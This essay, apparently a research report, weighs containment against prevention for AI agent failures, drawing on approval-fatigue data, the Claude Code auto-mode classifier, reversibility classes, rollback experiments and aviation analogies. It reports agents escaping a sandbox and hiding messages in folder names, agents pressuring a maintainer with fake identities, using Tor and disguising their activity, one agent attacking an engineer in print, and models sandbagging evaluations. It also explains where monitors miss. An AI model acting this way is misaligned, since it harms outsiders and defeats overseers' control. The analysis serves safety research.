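Part of the problem is that an agent's request for approval usually shows a command without its effects, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. A command to run a project's setup script looks routine, for example, but the script can contain anything. They analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. An uninformative request contributed to the problem in 31 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

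People who stop approving each step may still be watching. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Watching can work well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but people can't reliably interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds.

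### An automated brake

Anthropic now uses an automated check in place of many approval requests, and in August 2026 it became the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For riskier actions, such as running most commands, a fast model first checks whether the action looks dangerous. If it does, the model checks again with more careful reasoning before blocking it.

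The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

In Anthropic's tests, the check missed about 17 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorized. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

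In the experiment with paid testers, the check did much better than people, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, a very small gain for interrupting everyone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers' inattention made them easier to outperform. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

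Some harmful actions will get past any of these brakes, so it matters how easily people can undo them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that an agent's permission requests should show whether the action can be undone. People could then save their attention for the actions that can't be.

### Faster repair or fewer failures

Computer engineers have long measured the value of quick recovery with a formula for availability, the share of time that a system is working. Patterson (2002), in *An Introduction to Dependability*, gives it as:

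**Availability = time to failure / (time to failure + time to repair)**

A system that runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes an average of 10 hours to repair is available 99.0 percent of the time. Either halving the repair time to five hours or doubling the time between failures to 2,000 hours raises availability to 99.5 percent, which cuts downtime from about 87 hours a year to about 44.

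This equivalence is part of the case for recovery-oriented computing, which Patterson and colleagues set out in 2002. Their paper, *Recovery Oriented Computing*, treats hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved", and focuses on repair time. Its data from internet sites showed that operator error was the leading cause of outages, which is relevant to agents because they now do some of the operators' work.

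The two improvements reduce downtime equally, but they don't reduce the number of failures equally. Over 10,000 hours, the system with faster repairs fails about ten times, while the more reliable one fails about five times. If every failure also leaks a customer's records or sends a wrong payment, the more reliable system does half as much of that damage. Availability also doesn't count lost data, so a service that restarts in a minute has excellent availability even if its database is now empty.

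### Which actions can be undone

There are two main ways to deal with an agent's mistake afterwards. Rollback restores the system to a state recorded before the agent acted. Compensation offsets the mistake's effect without restoring that state, for example by refunding a wrong charge.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes according to how well these remedies work.

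| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing to undo | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1: restorable | Exact restoration of the earlier state | Editing a private file with a saved copy | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known action that gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table that someone can later remove | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
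| R3: hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | No way to recall or compensate for the effect | Sending private content to outsiders | Never act alone |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if three conditions are met. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

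The PocketOS deletion did not meet the second condition. A snapshot of the database existed, but only Railway could restore it, so the deletion seems to belong in R3 even though all the data came back.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They placed 333 tools in R0 and 115, or 21.5 percent, in R4. Those 115 are more than half of the 203 tools that can change something.

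These labels are drafts the researchers produced with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI system had suggested, and gave a class to 148. Of those, only 75 matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Since Sufi is a coauthor, this is weak evidence about which labels are right. But the disagreement shows that the classes leave a lot of room for judgment, especially about whether an outsider might see a change.

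### Why 21.5 percent and 0.8 percent can both be right

Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of 998,481 tool calls were irreversible. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the registry's figures, which look far less reassuring, because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it.

Suppose one of an agent's five tools, or 20 percent of them, sends email. If the agent makes 199 calls to read and edit files and then sends one email, only 0.5 percent of its calls are irreversible.

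Anthropic's sample also gives more weight to agents that make many small calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. The registry tends the other way because it starts from the broadest effect each tool can have, so a tool that can run any change to a database goes in R4 even if most of its changes are easy to reverse.

Neither figure measures the chance that a task includes an irreversible action. If 0.8 percent of calls were irreversible and they occurred at random, a task with 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. But irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so many long tasks would include none.

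Among the failure reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, the harm was at least partly permanent in 40 percent, repairable with substantial effort in 29 percent, and easy to repair in 31 percent. The true share of permanent harm may be lower, since public reports overrepresent permanent losses. But an agent whose actions are nearly all reversible can still do permanent damage in a large share of its serious failures.

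### Using the classes to stop an agent

The classes can help stop an agent in time only if they pick out the actions that matter. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the points where a rule based on the classes would have paused for approval. They compared this rule with a simpler one based on whether a tool reads or changes data.

The researchers could link an attack to a particular action in 29 runs. The class-based rule would have paused that action in all 29, and the simpler rule in 18. All 11 additional pauses came from the class-based rule treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When they treated such visits as ordinary reading, the class-based rule also caught only 18.

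In 1,209 runs without an attack, the class-based rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. It therefore did not reduce the number of requests, and a pause helps only if the person who sees it pays attention. The recordings all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so the experiment does not establish that the rule would have prevented any harm.

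### When undoing does more damage

A rollback can destroy good work along with the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes added a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. They repeated each case with four versions of the file and got the same result every time.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
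|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mistake undone | Mistake undone | Mistake undone |
| In a separate paragraph | Mistake undone, later work erased | Nothing changed, decision left to a person | Mistake undone, later work kept |
| On the same line | Mistake undone, later work erased | Nothing changed, decision left to a person | Nothing changed, decision left to a person |

Databases had the same problem. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, removing the table to undo the agent's change also deleted the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two would have counted the recovery as a success.

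Another experiment used Git, which stores a project's history as a series of saved versions. A colleague saved a version after the agent did, and the standard undo then removed the colleague's version from the history instead of the agent's. The colleague's file survived on disk.

The researchers chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so the results do not measure how often rollback fails. They also made the edits one at a time. Real systems can be harder to restore because people may keep working during the rollback.

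Restoring an agent to a checkpoint doesn't undo its actions outside the restored system. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, then crashes and returns to a checkpoint recorded before the payment. The payment has still gone through, but the agent no longer has a record of it and may pay again. Recovery can also restore a permission that someone has since withdrawn, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026). Of the 435 works covered by that survey, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

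Conventional software often avoids duplicate payments by attaching a key to each request, so that the bank can recognize a repeat. Wang and colleagues explain that this can fail for agents because, when retrying, an agent's model writes a new request instead of resending the original as an ordinary program would, and the new request may differ enough that the old key doesn't match.

*ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. For a payment, it checks the amount and recipient and ignores details such as timestamps. If the agent repeats a payment, the system returns the recorded result instead of paying again. If the recipient has changed, the system blocks the payment until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. The model could still mistake a repeat for a new payment.

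A restored agent can also make the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the agent and its environment but keeps a record of what went wrong. This raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on tests of long tasks. The method only works if it can fully restore the environment, so it doesn't solve the problem of the supplier's payment.

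### Keeping changes provisional

The surest way to undo a change is to keep it from becoming final until someone has checked it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that does this for an agent's edits. The agent works with the changed files, but the originals stay as they were until the user accepts the changes, and the agent cannot accept them itself.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. This addresses a common problem. In 68 percent of the misuse reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents found and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them.

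On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time with or without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less often with it. The user reviews the changes once at the end instead of approving many of them separately. That review still requires the user's attention, and the three missed cases suggest that harmful changes can look reasonable. YoloFS requires permission before an agent reads sensitive files, because a later review cannot undo a leak. It covers only files on the user's machine, so it cannot stop an agent from sending an email.

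Other designs apply the same idea to outside services. *Cordon* (2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. It collects the outside actions, checks them together, and releases them only if the set is acceptable. *Atomix* (2026) lets some reversible actions go ahead but holds irreversible ones until the transaction is settled. Waiting isn't always possible, because an agent may need confirmation of a flight before it can book the right hotel.

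Compensation, which means offsetting an action after it has happened, can help when the action has to happen immediately. A method called a saga splits a long job into smaller steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it. For example, if the system has booked a flight and the hotel booking then fails, it cancels the flight. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) credits the method to Garcia-Molina and Salem, who described it in 1987.

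A saga needs a correct offsetting action for every step, and some steps have none. Cancelling a flight may cost a fee, and a second email cannot make people forget the first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for asking a language model to find the right offsetting actions, since the model may invent one that doesn't work.

### Testing a repair before making it

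GuardedAct combines several of these ideas for agents that repair online services. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, designed it to choose from five kinds of repair, such as restarting a service or reversing a change to its settings. It first tries each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the system and estimates how much the repair would disrupt other services. It then calculates a score:

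**Rollback confidence = 1 − (disruption / largest disruption among the options) × (1 − reversibility)**

On a reversibility scale from 0 to 1, reversing a settings change scores 0.9 and a restart scores 0.1. GuardedAct carries out a repair by itself if the repair's rollback confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise asks a person. A restart that causes half the disruption of the worst option has a rollback confidence of 0.55, so it goes to a person. Reversing a settings change always has a rollback confidence of at least 0.9, so it goes ahead without asking.

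One weakness of the formula is that it compares each repair with the other options and has no fixed limit on disruption, so a risky restart can pass because another option is even worse.

GuardedAct was tested on a sample social network against five kinds of fault, with 100 trials of each. It was compared with a language model acting directly, a fixed rulebook, and a model limited to the same five repairs as GuardedAct but without any testing.

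| | Model acting directly | Fixed rulebook | Model limited to five repairs | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the system recovered | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks after a failed repair | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Average time to recover | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

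GuardedAct reduced the damage to other services by about 80 percent compared with the model acting directly. Limiting the model to five repairs was enough alone to achieve more than half of that reduction. GuardedAct also sent about a third of repairs to people, so the results don't all reflect what it could do alone. This may also explain its high rollback rate, because it tends to send people the repairs that are hardest to reverse.

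The researchers then removed parts of GuardedAct to see how much each contributed. Without the test copy, recovery fell by 10 to 12 percentage points for memory leaks and wrong settings, the two kinds of fault where the copy mattered most. Without the rollback-confidence rule, recovery fell by 14 to 20 points because some risky repairs went ahead and caused further failures. Blocking harmful repairs therefore helped the system recover and also protected other services.

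Making the threshold stricter, from 0.3 to 0.9, cut the harm rate from 12 percent to less than 2 percent, but it also raised the share of repairs sent to people from 5 to 80 percent and lowered recovery from 94 to 65 percent. At the strict end, people would face so many requests that they could develop the fatigue found among Claude Code's users.

Testing a repair on the copy takes about eight seconds, which is a short delay for most services. The test is only reliable if the copy has an accurate map of how the services depend on one another, and real systems change faster than their maps are updated. GuardedAct also relies on a correct diagnosis. If the diagnosis identifies the wrong service, a repair can look harmless in the test copy and go ahead without fixing anything.

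## Where does the comparison with physical harm break down?

Crash protection shields bodies from force. When an AI agent fails, it mostly damages data, money, privacy and trust. These differ from bodies in six ways that affect the choice between containing failures and preventing them, because they make some kinds of containment more valuable and others less reliable.

### Damage that doesn't stop by itself

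A crashing aircraft has a fixed amount of energy to lose, and once it has stopped, the impact can do no more harm. The damage an AI agent causes has no such limit, because copying a password or a bad instruction doesn't use it up.

The timeline OpenAI published after its agents attacked Hugging Face shows how long a failure can last. On May 12, 2026, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. Two weeks later, an agent used the store to reach the internet. By July 4, the agents' traffic had knocked the store offline, and engineers rebuilt it. One team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but those who led the response to the outage did not know that agents were using the store as a message board. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, almost ten weeks after the first note.

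Investigating an attack on an AI agent can expose other agents to it. After the exercise in which Claude sent out cloud passwords, Anthropic staff posted the attack prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read the chat, so the discussion had put the prompt in front of new targets.

Fire is the closest physical match to the harm an AI agent can cause, since it can keep killing people after an aircraft has stopped, as it did at Manchester. But a fire eventually runs out of fuel, and it can't spread to every other aircraft of the same type.

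Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, are a better precedent. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss them in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and society coped through faster patching, stronger browsers and operating systems, and rewards for people who report flaws. The adjustment was painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

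When harm can spread between agents, the case for containment is stronger, especially for early containment. Suppose a bad instruction starts in one agent and the number of affected agents doubles every hour. After five hours it has affected 32 agents, and after ten hours 1,024. Stopping it at five hours instead of ten therefore cuts the damage by 97 percent, whereas halving the number of outbreaks would only cut it by half. The advantage is smaller in practice because outbreaks slow down as they run out of targets. Still, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

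### What a backup can't restore

A passenger's death is permanent, but a company can restore a deleted database from the previous night's backup. For deletions, this difference favors containment.

Backups can't undo a leak. During the Hugging Face attack, some OpenAI agents copied private test data into a public dataset. The owner can delete such a dataset but not any copies other people have already made, so Waghmare and Sufi classify such disclosures as irreversible.

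The victim of a data leak may not know it happened, whereas a crash leaves wreckage and a deletion leaves files missing. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorized request.

Physical injuries also range from bruises that heal to deaths, and leaks similarly vary in whether the damage can be undone. A company can make a stolen password useless in minutes by replacing it, but it can't give a patient a new medical history. Trust falls in between. Customers who have received a convincing false message from a company's agent may doubt the next real one, and it can take years of accurate messages to change their minds.

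Prevention therefore matters more for secrets than for physical harm. Containment still helps only if it is set up in advance to keep the secret out of the agent's reach.

### No measured limit on harm

Nobody has measured how much fraud, exposure or manipulation a person can withstand, so designers of AI agents have no equivalent of the spinal force limits that engineers use to design aircraft seats.

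In March 2026 a software engineer rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent published an article attacking the engineer. Krueger (2026) counts this among several recent signs of danger in *Rogue AI is already here*. The agent's article could be a nuisance or end the engineer's career, depending on who reads it and whether they believe it.

Counting records or dollars only partly solves the problem. The online retailer in the earlier example could limit a leak to 400 customer records a day, but no test can establish that leaking 400 is tolerable. If one record contains the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, leaking that record alone may be intolerable.

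Attempts to measure much larger harms face the same difficulty. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) charted 12 scenarios from the research literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They used economic impact as a stand-in for both, on scales from 0 to 100 that they call arbitrary. To separate minor events from serious ones, they borrowed the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level disasters. That may help officials set priorities, but it is far too coarse for the engineer or the retailer.

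Human tolerance to force is also less exact than the crash rules make it look, because it varies from person to person. Some digital harms do have a clear threshold. For example, a company with $300,000 in the bank can't survive an uninsured loss of $400,000.

This difference favors neither containment nor prevention. Designers of containment have no target to build to, and people working on prevention have to decide which actions are bad enough to count as failures.

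### Harm to people who never chose the risk

An airline protects its own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but AI agents often harm people who have no relationship with the company running them.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing the hacking ability of seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, which is public software that anyone can propose changes to. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code.

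The maintainer refused. A member of the public also became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, so the incident is poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do this. It does show that the harm would have fallen on the maintainer and the people who use the software, none of whom gained anything from the test.

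Kolt (2024) argues that organizations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes, while competition pushes them to build ever more capable systems. Suppose a limit on an agent's network access costs a company $50,000 and avoids $200,000 of expected harm, of which only $30,000 would have fallen on the company. The limit has an expected net benefit to society of $150,000, but the company can expect to lose $20,000 by adopting it.

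Aviation accidents also harm bystanders, such as the people on the ground killed by the crash of Air India flight 171. And AI companies can face consequences for harming strangers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. But OpenAI is famous and its victim went public. A small company might face no consequences if its agent harms someone who can't trace the harm back to the company.

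Harm to outsiders weakens a company's incentive to invest in prevention and containment, without favoring one over the other, but it affects which kind of containment the company chooses. The company has good reason to pay for backups, which protect its own data, but is more likely to skip network limits, which mostly protect strangers.

### Barriers facing an agent that searches

A seat that passes a 16 g test will probably hold in a similar crash, because metal obeys the same physics in both. Passing a containment test is weaker evidence that a barrier will hold, because an agent that meets the barrier can try something else.

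OpenAI had tested the sandbox its agents escaped from. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the software store. After engineers closed one route, agents found another, and they restarted their message board by hiding messages in folder names. In the AISI tests, an agent used Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's restrictions. When someone publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

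Repeated attempts can defeat a barrier that looks strong in a single test. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Agents that share what they learn may have a higher chance, because each can build on earlier attempts by the others.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers of highly reliable equipment, raises a broader objection in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Engineers trust a bridge or a space probe because they know exactly what it should do, what conditions it will face, and why it works. Byrnes argues that they would know none of this about an AGI running a company, since the AGI's value comes from doing things nobody has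 thought of. A car may be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Similarly, a sandbox that has held thousands of ordinary agents may not hold a more capable one.

An agent can't find a password that was never in its sandbox, but few agents can do their jobs without access to something worth protecting.

Making agents less inclined to search is more promising. Many of OpenAI's agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It also found that running the model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more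 than 100-fold. Even without those safeguards, some agents that found the message board refused to take part.

Better instructions may not be enough. Some of AISI's tasks were set up wrongly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without breaking the rules. But in other runs it broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to succeed within them.

This difference strengthens the case for prevention more than the other five do. The less an agent probes its barriers, the more closely its behavior will match the conditions in which engineers tested them. But outside attackers will search for weaknesses however the agent is trained, so the barriers still have to withstand deliberate attempts to get through.

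### One fault in many copies

Aircraft of the same type share design faults, but they rarely crash at the same time. In late 2025, after an incident on a JetBlue flight, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on about 6,000 of the roughly 11,300 aircraft in its A320 family. For most of them, airlines only had to return to an earlier version of the software, which took about two hours (Reuters, *Airbus Issues Major A320 Recall, Threatening Global Flight Disruption*, 2025). European regulators ordered airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its first flight on November 30 or ground it (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025).

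Copies of an AI model can fail at the same moment, because the same input can reach all of them. Suppose a flawed web page misleads the agents of 50,000 companies on one afternoon and costs each company $2,000, for a total of $100 million. Making such faults rarer would make this loss less likely but wouldn't reduce its size. If each company had limited its own loss to $200, the total would be $10 million.

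Shared faults also weaken one of the main ways to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, which is to have one part check another. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay suggested that a data center full of AI systems could use this redundancy even if a few were untrustworthy. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions will together miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they have exactly the same blind spots. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents built on one model can all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement then makes the answer look reliable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same concern about safety techniques, since layers of protection help much less if they all fail under the same conditions.

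Buying models from different companies may reduce shared mistakes, but recent work suggests that this becomes less effective as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models that share a developer, a basic design or a similar size make more similar mistakes, which would support mixing suppliers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company.

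Software written by AI has a similar problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models, write 48 versions of one program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that many of the versions failed on the same inputs. It also warns that a model acting as a judge tends to favor models like itself. Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code may therefore share some weaknesses with the agent it checks.

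*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much of the agreement between models' failures is abnormal depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 tasks. If their failures were unrelated, they would both fail about 10 of the same tasks. But if 200 of the tasks are hard, and each model fails half of those and none of the rest, they would both fail about 50, simply because the same tasks are hard for both. The choice of baseline matters for explaining the overlap, but if one model is used to catch the other's mistakes, about 50 failures get through whatever the explanation.

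AI companies can stop and study their systems more easily than airlines can, which is the best reply to the danger of shared faults. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it everywhere without visiting customers. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can repeat a real crash with different seats to see who would have lived, but OpenAI could run its automated review system over records of the agents' actions, and it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

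A recall is harder for open-weight models because anyone can download and run them. Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A recall also can't start until somebody notices the fault, and by then thousands of agents may have acted on it. Shared faults therefore strengthen the case for containment, provided that the limits on an agent don't depend on the same model as the agent.

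### Failures with no known survivable form

Many agent failures resemble survivable crashes. A company can recover from a deleted database if it has a recent copy elsewhere, from a run of wrong refunds if a cap stopped them early, and from a stolen password if it changes it in time. A leak of medical records is only partly like this. The patients whose records leaked can't get their privacy back, but a limit on the agent's access can protect other patients' records.

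A lasting loss of human control over AI has no known survivable form. Containment and recovery both depend on people still being able to stop the system and repair the damage, so neither would be possible if people permanently lost that ability.

Researchers who plan for loss of control over AI make a distinction much like the one between survivable and unsurvivable crashes. Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "bounded" if people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" if it is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible.

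Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can move some cases from impossible to merely costly, which would widen the range of failures that designers can plan for. For example, hardware could be built to run autonomous systems only with cryptographic approval from a person, and power stations could have shutdown controls that work only by hand. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading, could stop multi-agent systems that run out of control by accident.

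An AI system that deliberately resisted control would be much harder to stop. It might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, which people would have to find and remove before turning the networks back on. In the worst case, the response could include cutting off electrical power, which would itself do catastrophic damage. No one has tested these measures against such a system, so Gruetzemacher's claim that they could decide the outcome is still a hypothesis.

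People who take the danger seriously don't think trial and error can deal with it. Byrnes expects future AI systems to be faster, more numerous and more competent than people, and argues that they would have to behave well the first time they could entrench their own power, with "no do-overs". Stix and colleagues think society will very likely face a threat of losing control of AI eventually, partly because a malfunction could cause one even if researchers had worked out how to give AI the right goals. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

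Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse, and recommends resilience instead. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

Other critics object to how people describe the recent incidents. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, thinks the AI companies' finances should have been the bigger story of the summer. Fortune (2026) says phrases like "going rogue" help the companies, because people seem less responsible if the public believes that agents act on their own. The AISI case partly supports this, since people chose to turn off the filters and leave the internet connection open. But a company can be fully responsible for a system it can't control, so the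 criticism doesn't settle how large the danger is.

The incidents of July 2026 do not strongly support either side. They show that agents can get past barriers and deceive people without being told to. But OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test, and people stopped them after realizing what was happening. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the first alert. Neither case shows that people could lose control permanently. The history of internet worms is not very reassuring, though, because a worm repeats what its author wrote, while these agents changed their methods when blocked.

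The disagreement strongly affects the choice between containment and prevention. Anyone who thinks a permanent loss of control is possible has to put prevention first for that kind of failure, since no backup or spending cap would make it less severe. Prevention includes denying AI systems the access they would need to take control. Someone who thinks such a loss is impossible only has to plan for failures that people would still be around to repair.

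## Is a limit on damage easier to verify than a low failure rate?

A company can check that its agent's refund limit is $500 by having the agent request a $501 refund. To show that the agent makes a harmful refund less than once in a million tasks, the company would need to observe about three million tasks without one. This difference is probably the best practical argument for containment. It matters most for rare failures, because common ones are easy to measure.

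### How many clean tests a low rate needs

By the rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher failure rate, all *n* tests would pass less than 5 percent of the time.

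An agent that completes 3,000 tests without a failure supports a claim that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. A claim of less than one in a million requires three million tests without a failure, which would take 25 years at a company that gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month. If one task failed along the way, the company would need about 4.7 million tasks in total.

Ordinary testing works well for more common failures. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, and one public benchmark has 520 prompts. But 520 clean results do little to distinguish a model that causes harm once in 1,000 attempts from one that causes it once in 2,000. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would then be only 56 percent sure that the model was the safer one.

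Skilled attacks can provide more evidence than passive tests. Kaur describes an attack that works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One such attack that fails provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above. But testers rarely know those percentages for a failure nobody has seen.

Forecasting may also help. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful response and studied how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. If the pattern continues, thousands of tests could support a prediction about millions of uses. But *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates of an agent's risk depend on assumptions that audits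 do not test, and that different assumptions can change the result substantially.

### The limits of more testing

Aviation faced this problem in the early 1990s, when some critical aircraft equipment was required to fail less than once per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

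Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Fixing faults helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to show up first. In one system they describe, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

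AI agents are easier to test in one respect, because many copies can work in parallel. If a task takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies could finish three million tasks in three weeks. Butler and Finelli noted that even extremely low failure rates are measurable if a system acts rarely and testers can run it quickly.

But even when simulated runs are easy to produce, other doubts remain, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. People have to trust the simulated environment and the program that decides whether each run passed. If that program can't recognize a certain kind of leak, three million runs won't reveal it.

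A new model also makes earlier results less relevant. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent that wiped a personal website in July ran on Opus 5. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a month would complete about 30,000 in three months. Even if none failed, that would only support a failure rate below one in 10,000, and the company might then switch models and have to start again.

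Models may also detect a test and behave differently during it. Kaur notes that some can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. More tests of the same kind would then show only how the model behaves in tests.

### Combining two modest claims

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems so that software does not have to be extremely reliable. Under UK nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

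The same approach can work for agents. The containment failure probability is the chance that, given a failure, the damage gets past the limits set for it. This gives a second formula:

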